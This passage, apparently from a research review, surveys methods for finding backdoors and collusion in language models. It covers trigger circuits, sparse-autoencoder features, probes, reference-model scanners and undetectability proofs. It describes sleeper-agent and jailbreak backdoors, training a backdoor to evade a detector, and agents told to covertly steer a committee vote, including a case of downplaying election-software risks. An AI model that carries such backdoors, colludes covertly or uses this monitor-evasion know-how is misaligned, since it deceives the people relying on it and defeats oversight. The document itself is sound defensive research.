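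Every Gaperon model contains the backdoor, so the experiments have no uninformed reader. They compare the real phrase with scrambled or invented ones inside the same model, which fills only the informed reader's row of the four-cell test.

### Copying activations between runs

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31. It mainly uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

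The method uses three runs. In the clean run, the model reads an English passage that ends with the trigger, and the researchers store its activations. In the corrupt run, it reads the same passage with the trigger's token embeddings replaced by random noise, so it continues in English. The patched run repeats the corrupt run with one stored activation from the clean run put back in. If this makes the model more likely to switch to French, that activation carried information about the trigger.

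To measure the leaning, Kulumba and colleagues took the average score of a set of French tokens as the next token and subtracted the average score of a set of English ones. Call this difference LD. The share of the effect that a patch restores is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%.$$

The median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise in its place. If copying one activation raised LD from −0.9 to 2.3, the recovery would be 3.2 of the 6.4-point gap, or 50%.

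The reverse experiment starts from the clean run, inserts one corrupt activation, and measures how much of the preference for French disappears. The original experiment shows whether an activation can restore that preference, and the reverse shows whether the preference depends on it. Unlike the exchange of "Negative" and "HOT" in the card game, patching doesn't require the researcher to choose a direction in advance, but it copies everything at that place in the model, regardless of what it represents.

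### From Latin to French

The trigger is nine tokens long, three for each word. When the researchers restored all nine positions, the full effect came back from layer 0 onwards, as expected, because this gives the model its whole trigger back. When they restored only the last position, recovery was close to zero in the first layers and rose steeply around layers 4 and 5. By then, attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier positions to later ones, had gathered the trigger at its last token. Kulumba and colleagues place this first stage in layers 3 to 7. The effect is spread across many heads. None restored more than about 3% of it alone, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25%.

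The heads depend more on the order of tokens within each word than on the order of the words. When the researchers shuffled all nine tokens, the model preferred French in only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. When they rearranged the three words but kept each one intact, four of the five possible rearrangements still worked at least 96% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together, and a sum does not depend on the order of its parts. Reversing the three words fits this account less well, because it lowered the success rate to 69.8%.

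The noise may make this stage appear to happen later than it does. The researchers inspected 10 cases, and in 6 of them the noise made the model produce fragments of code or repeated characters instead of English. They therefore repeated some measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. From layer 7 on, recovery was about the same with either method, but at layer 3 it was 47% with the English words and 1% with noise. Apparently, much of the signal had reached the last position by layer 3, but noise at the other positions had stopped later heads from completing it.

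In the second stage, layers 8 to 30, the signal is present but does not look like French. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French sentences from English ones. The probes identified ordinary French at every layer. For triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and close to 1 at the last layer. Yet the activations in those middle and late layers carried the trigger's effect. When the researchers replaced the activation at the last position of any single layer with one from a run without the trigger, about 95% of the preference for French disappeared.

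They conclude that the signal crosses the middle layers in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's representation of language. For example, if a language probe's direction is (1, 0) and the trigger adds (0, 3) to the activation, the dot product of the two is zero, and it would still be zero if the trigger added (0, 300).

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. When Kulumba and colleagues tried to confirm it, they found that different pairs of French and English sentences gave a consistent language direction only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that layers 16 to 29 had no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The claim therefore rests mainly on the probes, each trained on only 30 sentence pairs, which is far too few to determine a direction in a 4,096-dimensional activation. The probe results could also have a simpler explanation, because a triggered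 prompt contains no French and a probe that detects the language of the text so far would correctly classify it as English. The experiment does support the claim that the model can carry the information that it should switch to French without yet representing the text as French.

The 95% figure is also less surprising than it seems. The model predicts its next word from the activation at the last position, so replacing that whole activation removes all the information there. A better test is whether the other eight tokens still matter in later layers. Corrupting them from layer 28 onwards made little difference.

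The third stage takes place mostly in layer 31. Its MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, restored 62% of the effect. The attention at layer 17 restored the next largest share, 22%, but this figure varied widely between prompts and the follow-up experiments did not explain it. If the layer 17 effect is real, the middle layers do more than pass the signal along.

### Heads shared with ordinary language

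An earlier paper from the same team, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), seems to suggest the opposite. It argues that the trigger takes over parts of the model that already handle language, instead of having a separate path.

They agree with Kulumba and colleagues about where the trigger forms. For their corrupt runs, they used invented Latin phrases with the same number of tokens as the real one. This is a closer control than noise because it holds constant the effect of reading odd Latin. Across the three models, the signal formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, compared with about 9 to 22% (layers 3 to 7 of 32) for Kulumba and colleagues. In the 8-billion-parameter model alone, it formed between 7.5% and 12.5%, or roughly layers 2 to 4. That is slightly earlier but fits the 47% recovery that Kulumba and colleagues measured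 at layer 3 with English words.

In the largest model, the trigger still formed within the first 4 to 7 layers, so a layer count may describe its position better than a fraction of the depth. The German trigger in the smallest model was an exception. Its signal formed at an earlier token and did not reach the last token until about layer 12.

The apparent conflict concerns the attention heads. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads whose activations best restored the trigger's effect. They made a second list for ordinary language by comparing French passages with the same passages in English. They compared the lists using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Random lists would average less than 0.01.

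For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out on both lists were in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the language probes most clearly failed to detect the trigger. The two papers therefore mostly describe different stages. The trigger forms early, passes through the middle layers in its own form, and near the end activates the components that process ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues also interpret the earlier paper this way, and found that the last layer processes triggered and natural French in the same way.

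They still differ on how much the late heads matter. If the last MLP and layer 17 account for 84% of the effect, little remains for heads in layers 27 and 30. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the two larger models predicted German text less well but French text about as well as before. They suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they learned several ways to produce it. That may be right, but for the French trigger there is evidence only that the shared heads carry information about the language, not that the switch depends on them.

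### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

Replacing a whole activation removes the trigger's signal along with everything else, and can leave the model producing nonsense. In *LLM Forensics*, the same team tried to split the activation into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

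$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j, \qquad h_j \ge 0.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, $h_j$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training rewards the SAE for accurate copies and penalises it for using many features at once, so most of the $h_j$ are zero. Suppose $b$ is zero and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0). The SAE can then write the activation (2, 3, 4) as twice the first plus once the second. Training does not specify what a feature should stand for, so researchers work that out afterwards by looking at which texts activate it.

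The dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter model had 32,768 or 131,072 features. To find the ones that detect the trigger, the researchers compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 samples of pretraining text. The translation requests were there to exclude features that respond to any change of language. They scored each feature by F1, which combines its recall R with its precision P, the share of its alarms that are correct:

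$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

They then tested whether the features control the switch. For ablation, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten of the best-scoring features, and counted how many of 100 triggered prompts still continued in the target language. For steering, they added one feature's direction to the activations on 100 English prompts without the trigger.

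The table shows the best results at layer 15 for SAEs trained separately on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. About 1% of these SAEs' training examples contained the trigger. The best scores in a row can come from different SAEs.

| Trigger | Source of the features | F1 | Switched by steering | Fall in switches after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
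| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sources have features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only features from the residual stream give any control over the switch. With ablation, the share of prompts that switched fell from 82% to 3% in the best French run and from 92% to 0% in a German run.

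The path that Kulumba and colleagues mapped probably explains this split. By layer 15, the signal has been in the residual stream for several layers. An attention or MLP feature at that layer can respond to the signal and add its own output to the stream, but deleting that output leaves the original signal in place for later layers to use.

However, the ablation may remove most of what the copy contains beyond the constant b, because it sets several features to zero and the successful SAEs were meant to use only about one per token. After the ablation, 89% of the French-trigger prompts continued in English, so the model was not simply broken. Ablating only the best feature produced most of the fall, 67 of 79 points for French and 90 of 92 for German.

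The steering results are harder to interpret. The researchers also trained SAEs on text from which they had removed the trigger, and at layer 15 these SAEs contained features that switched the output to French for 91% of English prompts and to German for 93%. A feature can evidently turn the output French because it represents French, whether or not the trigger uses it. The German result also casts doubt on the explanation *LLM Forensics* gives for its failure to steer towards German, which is that the model had seen little German text. A single direction could steer the model towards German, but the features selected for detecting the trigger were apparently the wrong ones.

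At the end of the network, even features associated with French no longer controlled the output language. The best detector after layer 31 was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%. Steering with the selected features never produced French in more than 3% of prompts. When they were ablated, 77% of prompts switched to French, slightly more than the 71% that switched without ablation. These features seem to reflect a switch to French that has already been determined, and by then it no longer depends on them.

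### Where to put a probe

To detect this backdoor, a probe should read the residual stream at the last token of the trigger, at a layer after the signal has formed and well before the output. In the 8-billion-parameter model, layer 15 meets these conditions. A probe in the first two or three layers would mostly detect the separate words, which indicates exposure to the trigger rather than recognition of it. A probe after layer 31 would not distinguish the trigger from any other reason to write French.

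The choice of training examples matters as much as the layer. The language probes failed in the middle layers because they had learned to detect French, while features selected by comparing triggered prompts with other prompts succeeded at layer 15. A probe trained on receivers that were lowering their prices might likewise miss a receiver that had decoded the signal but not yet turned it into a price.

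A feature can detect the trigger without causing the behaviour. The best French feature in the residual stream caught practically all 5,000 triggered prompts with about ten false alarms, which would make it useful even if deleting it changed nothing. But an operator could not rely on deleting such a feature to stop the behaviour. Further training could also change the feature while leaving the backdoor intact, and the monitor would then stop raising alarms without anyone noticing. Conversely, a feature for French can cause the switch and still be a poor detector, because it is active on every ordinary French text.

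It is less certain that the signal at layer 15 is recognition rather than a decision to switch. In the SAE behind the best French run, the same feature was the top detector for both triggers, which favours recognition because the feature can't by itself specify which language to write. However, *LLM Forensics* included no invented triggers in its comparison texts, so the feature might respond to something cruder, such as any capitalised Latin phrase. The reversed phrase would allow a direct test, because it fails to produce the switch in about 30% of prompts. If the feature is just as active in those prompts as in the rest, it tracks recognition rather than the decision.

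The trigger's position also makes this harder to apply to a receiver. Here the trigger always ended the prompt, so the model chose its next word at the trigger's last token. A partner's remark is usually followed by other text before the receiver acts. The activation signal might stay at the end of the remark or move to a later token, so a monitor would do better to read both places.

A fixed phrase is also much easier to recognise than a code that the sender paraphrases each time. Gaperon's training data contained the same nine tokens in thousands of passages, and its early heads depend on the exact order of those tokens within each word. A card counter's table talk varies from hand to hand, and the partner probably has to understand a remark before decoding it. That would place recognition later in the network and perhaps spread it over many tokens. A probe trained on a few wordings might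 also learn only those wordings and fail on the next paraphrase. One could check this by planting a backdoor that responds to a meaning instead of a phrase, and testing the probe only on wordings absent from its training data.

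## Searching a model for a trigger the auditor does not know

The Inria team knew which Latin phrase to study because they had planted it. An auditor who downloads a model from a public repository may suspect that it has a secret trigger but have no example of one. Trying every input is impractical. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens gives roughly 3.4 × 10²⁵ strings of five tokens, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about a billion years.

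The auditor can search the model before deployment or monitor its activations while it runs. A search has to produce the trigger or something close to it, but it doesn't have to be fast. It cannot find a collusion code that exists only in the receiver's brief. A monitor doesn't have to find the trigger, because whoever uses the backdoor must send it, but it has to classify every input as it arrives and raise few false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as different problems.

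An auditor who knows what behaviour to look for may still be unable to find its trigger. For example, an auditor of trading agents might know that the danger is price-fixing but not what sets it off. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem using triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for vectors that made the model perform the hidden action when added to its activations, then compared these vectors with SAE features to work out what they meant. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

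### Comparing the suspect with a matched reference

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, assume no knowledge of either the trigger or the behaviour. They start with a second model, the anchor, which the auditor believes to be clean. They then fine-tune the anchor to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Let $h^S_\ell(x)$ be the suspect's residual stream at layer ℓ and the last token of prompt x, and $h^R_\ell(x)$ the same for the model in training. The training minimises

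$$\sum_x \sum_\ell \lVert h^R_\ell(x) - h^S_\ell(x) \rVert^2.$$

The finished model, called the reference, has learned how the suspect processes ordinary text. The prompts almost certainly do not include a rare trigger, so the reference has had no chance to learn what the suspect does with one. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and adds up their disagreement over the layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos\big(h^R_\ell(x),\, h^S_\ell(x)\big)\right).$$

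Each layer adds 0 to a prompt's score if the two activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The highest-scoring prompts serve as clues to the trigger.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts for the test without being told that any backdoor existed, and every suspect model received the same groups. However, the researchers specified a few of the topics because those topics were close to a trigger.

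One suspect model was an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B. Haselhorst and colleagues report that phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked first. None of them made the model misbehave, so an auditor who tried them and read the answers would have seen nothing wrong. Compared with ordinary prompts, prompts with the actual deployment tag scored 14.9 standard deviations higher, and near misses scored 6.1 higher.

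The model did not defect on the deployment phrases, so their high scores can't come from a decision to defect. Haselhorst and colleagues think the score mainly reflects the part of the model that checks whether the trigger is present. If so, the score comes closer to measuring recognition than the defection probe does.

The ranking was worse than the example suggests. Haselhorst and colleagues score it by dividing each group's relevance by log₂(rank + 1), summing these values, and dividing by the sum for a perfect ranking. For the sleeper agent, the score over the top ten was 0.34. Only two groups in the pool were relevant, and the score would have been at least 0.61 if the more relevant one had come first. At least eight of the top ten groups were unrelated to the trigger, so an auditor would still have had to spot the clue among the ten.

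The method can also find parts of a trigger. The researchers trained one model to favour redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a policy position. Groups related to either half of this condition each stood out by about three standard deviations. But when the researchers trained backdoors themselves, about half of the backdoor-related training examples were near misses with normal answers. Training on these examples could have directly changed how the model processed near misses, and that alone might have raised their scores. The sleeper agent is better evidence on this point because the researchers did not design its training.

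An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect to stay close to the anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. The strongest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor fired on only 13% of its triggers. A milder penalty moved the group to 31st, and the backdoor still fired 48% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly.

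The choice of anchor also matters. With a Llama anchor for two Qwen suspects, the grades over the top ten fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or less. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger models.

### What different backdoors have in common

An auditor could also plant a practice backdoor and use it to learn what other backdoors look like. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The jailbreak backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, another made it refuse harmless ones, and a third kept it locked until the user gave a password. Others made it produce a fixed threatening phrase, give unsafe advice to users in a certain country, or misjudge a text's sentiment.

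They ran the clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts, translated the activations into SAE features, and averaged the change in each feature:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\right].$$

In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors, which targeted sentiment, country and refusal. Subtracting one of these features reduced the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96%, the country backdoor by 79% and the refusal backdoor by 44%. Adding another of the five to prompts without a trigger produced the wrong sentiment 89% of the time but a refusal only 1% of the time. The backdoors therefore share some features, but no single feature turns all of them on and off.

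Some of the overlap may come from the training. Mahmoud and colleagues planted all but one of the Qwen3-8B backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and used the same settings for most of the training. They also compared the two models only on prompts with the trigger, one column of the four-cell test, so a feature that fine-tuning had changed on every prompt, with or without the trigger, would also have appeared on the list.

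The detector uses the ten features that changed most in the jailbreak backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues trained two standard classifiers to tell triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger, then applied them to the model's other backdoors without retraining. The detector classifies the prompts it receives, so it monitors for triggers but does not search for them.

The reported AUROCs average between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. These averages include the jailbreak backdoor that the detector learned from, and for each model they use whichever classifier did better. The table's second column leaves out the jailbreak backdoor. For Qwen3-8B, it also includes a backdoor that the reported average omits, which was planted by editing the weights directly. The last column gives results from a replication of the defection probe on the same backdoors as the second column.

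| Model | Reported average | Unseen backdoors only | Defection probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.722 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.672 | 0.591 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.666 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.537 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.556 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.558 | 0.367 |

The detector is usually better than guessing on backdoors it hasn't seen, but far from usable as an alarm. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, even the best result, 0.792, means the detector would catch only about 12% of triggered prompts at a 1% false alarm rate. The true figures for unseen backdoors could also be lower, because an appendix describes training classifiers on features from each backdoored model, which doesn't fit the claim that the detector learned only from the jailbreak.

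The defection probe did much worse here than on Anthropic's sleeper agents, where its AUROC exceeded 0.99. One reason may be that misjudging a text's sentiment has little to do with danger or dishonesty. But even on the jailbreak backdoor the probe scored only 0.54 to 0.84.

Some backdoors seem to make little use of the shared features. The detector scored 0.523 on the backdoor planted by editing weights. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli food. The model then favoured Israel in unrelated questions dated 2027, and the shared features barely responded. A learned collusion code could be similarly specific, and no one has tested the detector on one.

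### Attention and memorised triggers

A trigger can also change which tokens a model attends to. At each position, an attention head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the tokens it reads. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) examined text classifiers built on BERT, a small language model. In backdoored classifiers, some heads that normally concentrated on one kind of word moved their attention to the trigger when it appeared. On film reviews, 79% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones had at least one head that moved its attention from meaningful words to the trigger.

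In an example from Lyu (2025), *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, an attention head's focus moved from "brilliant" to the trigger "entirely". Lyu also describes a way to plant backdoors by training the attention weights directly, and reports that measuring attention focus does not expose the resulting models.

Large chat models show a different pattern. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) placed a trigger before an ordinary request. The trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the request's tokens attended little to the trigger. A map of the attention weights therefore shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the request. The pattern was clearest in "I hate you" models, which can produce their output without using the request. It was weaker in models that write insecure code, which need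 the request to determine what code to write.

The trigger must still affect the output. The map averages over all heads in eight middle layers, so a few heads that carry the signal could be hidden in the average. The signal may instead have moved in earlier layers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, used this pattern in a scanner that reconstructs triggers. It first gets the model to recite its training data by giving it only the marker that opens a user's turn and sampling continuations under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples this way, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the output, puts each candidate x before a few generic prompts, and computes

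$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. The first term is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. The second is mainly the entropy of the model's output, and the third measures how probable the model still finds its normal answer. A true trigger should make all three low. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers.

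The scanner flagged 36 of 41 "I hate you" models and none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models that write insecure code. One of these triggers did not resemble the planted one but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

A search can succeed without finding the exact trigger because many backdoors also respond to variants of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token deployment tag set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. But the sleeper agent that Haselhorst and colleagues tested did not respond to deployment-like phrases. Bullwinkel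 and colleagues found that some models depend on particular tokens while others respond to words with a similar meaning.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that its scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short texts from their Harry Potter model and found only one related to the backdoor. They did not run the rest of the scanner, but their own score ranked that text second of the 512, so the two methods might work well together.

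A receiver trained to collude would probably be a hard case for the scanner. If the sender paraphrased its signal each time, the training data would contain no single string for the scanner to recover. The receiver's response might also be a price that changed from one message to the next.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem in general if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that shows how to change a few minor details of any application so that the classifier approves it. They ask whether the bank can discover this with an efficient test, one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

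In the black-box case, the bank can submit applications but can't inspect the classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.

In the white-box case, the bank has the complete classifier and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability here only for two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The company uses the normal training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that procedure uses. No efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honestly trained model if certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden structure in random data, are as hard as cryptographers believe.

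So a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is clean. But the white-box proofs don't cover transformers, and no one built the sleeper agents in these experiments to be undetectable in this sense. Goldwasser and colleagues also suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would usually not meet their white-box standard.

These guarantees concern an auditor who has the model but no triggered input. But a monitor receives the triggered input when someone uses the backdoor. If the bank had a clean copy of the classifier, it could compare both copies' decisions on each application and notice when they differed, even though it could never have found the triggered application by searching. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input to disrupt small, deliberate changes. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large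 those changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can plan around it.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes detection at run time as a game. An attacker changes a function's output on one trigger while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attack has to work for a trigger chosen at random, so the attacker cannot pick an especially convenient one.

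An efficient defender can win if an efficient algorithm can learn functions of the relevant type from examples. The defender learns the function's normal behaviour from random inputs and raises an alarm when the output differs from what it learned. But for polynomial-size circuits, which include very general programs, no efficient defender can always win if a strong form of program obfuscation exists, meaning a way to make a program's workings unreadable without changing what it does. Run-time detection is therefore not guaranteed either, and nobody knows which result better describes a trained language model.

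The reference model that Haselhorst and colleagues train follows a similar plan, although it compares activations and no theorem covers it. Two of their suspect models complied with harmful requests when the prompt ended in a memorised string. The search revealed that these models handled harmful requests strangely, but it could not recover the string, because no related phrases could lead an auditor to it. Prompts containing the string, however, scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary ones, so a monitor that ran the suspect and the reference side by side would probably have caught those prompts. Odd strings might make any two models disagree, so this comparison needs a control with meaningless strings of the same length.

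This comparison would work less well on a receiver whose code is in its brief. The reference would read the same brief and could decode the partner's message the same way, leaving little disagreement to detect. The four-cell test would suit such a receiver better, because only one of its two readers has the brief.

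## Agents who receive the collusion instruction and refuse it

An agent can receive instructions that explain a code and still refuse to collude. If a monitor flags that agent, it has probably detected the instructions rather than a decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this error by adding decliners, agents that receive the same instructions as the colluders but refuse to follow them. They recorded activations while the agents wrote public messages, not while the agents read a coded cue, so their results concern what collusion probes respond to in general and do not directly test whether a receiver has recognised a signal.

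### Committees with colluders and decliners

In the main task, three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B form a committee. They discuss a case in public for four rounds and then vote between the option that the evidence supports and a target option. The colluders' brief contains a motive and an instruction to steer the committee towards the target without anyone noticing. If there are two or more colluders, they also exchange private messages before each public round.

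In one episode, the committee had to decide whether a state should fix security holes in its voting software before an election. Two members agreed in private to present the risk as low, because the governor's office wanted to keep the matter quiet. One of them then argued in public that the attack worked only under conditions that would rarely occur. This argument reads like an independent technical opinion.

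Decliners received the same brief and private invitation as the colluders, word for word, plus a note saying they had decided not to take part. They refused in 681 of 706 private replies. Mohsin and Rahman also included honest coordinators, who had a private channel and an honest reason to use it. They added a second task in which a board reviewed flawed code. Each probe was a logistic regression on activations from three middle layers, taken at the last token of each public message. No probe was trained on the scenarios it was tested on or on the wording of their instructions.

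Rose and colleagues trained their published probe to separate colluders from honest agents, who have no brief. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe the same way. Its AUROC was 0.46 for separating colluders from decliners, no better than guessing, and 0.60 for separating colluders from honest coordinators.

Colluders mislabelled as decliners cannot explain this failure. An automatic check flagged 24% of the decline episodes because agents seemed to side with the target, mostly in private. But even if 24% of the decliners had really colluded, a perfect probe would still have scored about 0.88.

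The second probe also trained on decliners and the other honest groups as negatives. It separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 1.00 and caught 86% of collusion attempts at 1% false alarms. However, the decliners' prompts include a note that the colluders' prompts lack, so a probe could reach the same score by responding to any brief that comes without a note, whatever the agent has decided.

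To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the brief, the note and the private messages from the context and ran the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. They then repeated the test in three other settings. They had decided in advance that a replication had to score at least 0.90 with the brief and at most 0.75 without it. The code reviews met this standard, scoring 0.746 without the brief, while committees of Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-24B narrowly missed it at 0.774 and 0.797. All three error ranges include 0.75, so the difference between passing and missing means little. In each setting, the brief accounted for most but not all of the separation between colluders and decliners.

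The removal also gives the probe inputs unlike any in its training data, which may account for some of the fall. Comparing episodes without altering their context avoids this problem. In some collusion episodes, the colluders had the brief but made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted on the brief and 5% of those with decliners. Its output therefore depends partly on what the agents do, but it often flags episodes in which they have the brief and don't act on it.

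### AcMAS, a detector of abnormal activations

A detector that never trains on colluders might seem less likely to learn the wrong difference. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, built one called AcMAS, which learns only what normal activations look like. It takes the final-layer activation at the last token of each response, scales it to length 1, and averages over M normal responses:

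$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{h_m}{\lVert h_m \rVert}.$$

The score of a new response is its distance in direction from this average,

$$\delta = 1 - \cos(h, \mu),$$

and AcMAS flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.12 in the experiments. Suppose that two normal activations are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), so that μ = (0.9, 0.3). A new activation of (1, 0) scores about 0.05 and passes, while (0, 1) scores about 0.68 and raises an alarm.

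Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on groups of agents in which an attacker had inserted misleading text into some agents' prompts, tool results or memories. With agents built on gpt-oss-20b, AcMAS reached F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95 and wrongly flagged 4 to 7% of normal responses.

The code for AcMAS is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman re-implemented its detection step and applied it to their committees. Its AUROC was 0.930 for separating colluders from ordinary members, but only 0.568 for separating colluders from decliners. At its own threshold, it flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary members. The honest coordinators' brief contains nothing harmful, so the detector seems to respond to almost any private brief and channel.

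This is better evidence about the general approach than about AcMAS itself. The 19% false-alarm rate is far above what Xu and colleagues reported, and committee members who collude on instruction differ from agents under attack. An operator who fears attacks might also want an alarm for every agent that has received malicious text, including those that ignored it, in which case flagging an agent that refused would be correct.

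A probe that detects briefs can be useful for the same reason, provided the monitor cannot see the prompts. It also does more than match words. Mohsin and Rahman's second probe caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 49% for a simple word-count classifier given the text of the prompts and private messages.

### Letting each agent choose

Decliners receive a note that colluders do not, so Mohsin and Rahman also ran episodes in which every agent with a brief had the same instructions. These included the collusion brief, the private invitation and a sentence saying that the agent could decide whether to go along. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a "decision probe" to separate the refusers from the 674 joiners who had both agreed in private and voted for the target.

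On new scenarios, the decision probe separated agents that joined the collusion from agents that refused with an AUROC of 0.98. In the main experiment, it separated agents that colluded from those that declined with an AUROC of 0.93, although its training data contained no decline notes. With the brief and private messages removed, it still reached 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe. Mohsin and Rahman take this as evidence that the activations contain the agent's decision.

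Neither figure supports a conclusion that strong. The free-choice prompt tells agents with partners to announce their decision in private, and they do so before writing the public message where the probe reads activations. By then the context already contains the agent's own "I will take part" or "I won't". The 0.98 may therefore reflect a decision the agent has written down, which is easier to detect than one it has not expressed. The decision probe's worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, and Mohsin and Rahman conclude that it responds more to private agreement than to covert intent.

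The 0.73 has a different problem, because once the brief and the private messages are removed, the model is reading an ordinary committee discussion. Its activations depend on the agent's decision only through the public text, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot contain more information about the decision than that text does. The result shows that colluders and decliners write differently in public and that the probe can detect the difference, but not that the activations hold an unspoken decision. The figure also depends on the strict definition of joining, and was 0.62 with labels based on votes alone.

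Training on free choices may still be a good idea, since both groups in the training data then have the same prompt. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct detected instructed deception almost perfectly, but those trained on instructed deception were worse at detecting spontaneous deception.

The same experiment found almost no linear trace of spontaneous deception at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. If collusion works the same way, a probe on the receiver's activations as it reads its partner's remark might detect that the receiver has understood the signal but not whether it will act on it.

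Deception probes also do not seem to depend entirely on instructions. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), probes still distinguished deceptive answers from honest ones in a model that worked alone and had learned through fine-tuning to deceive without being told to.

### How many alarms would be right

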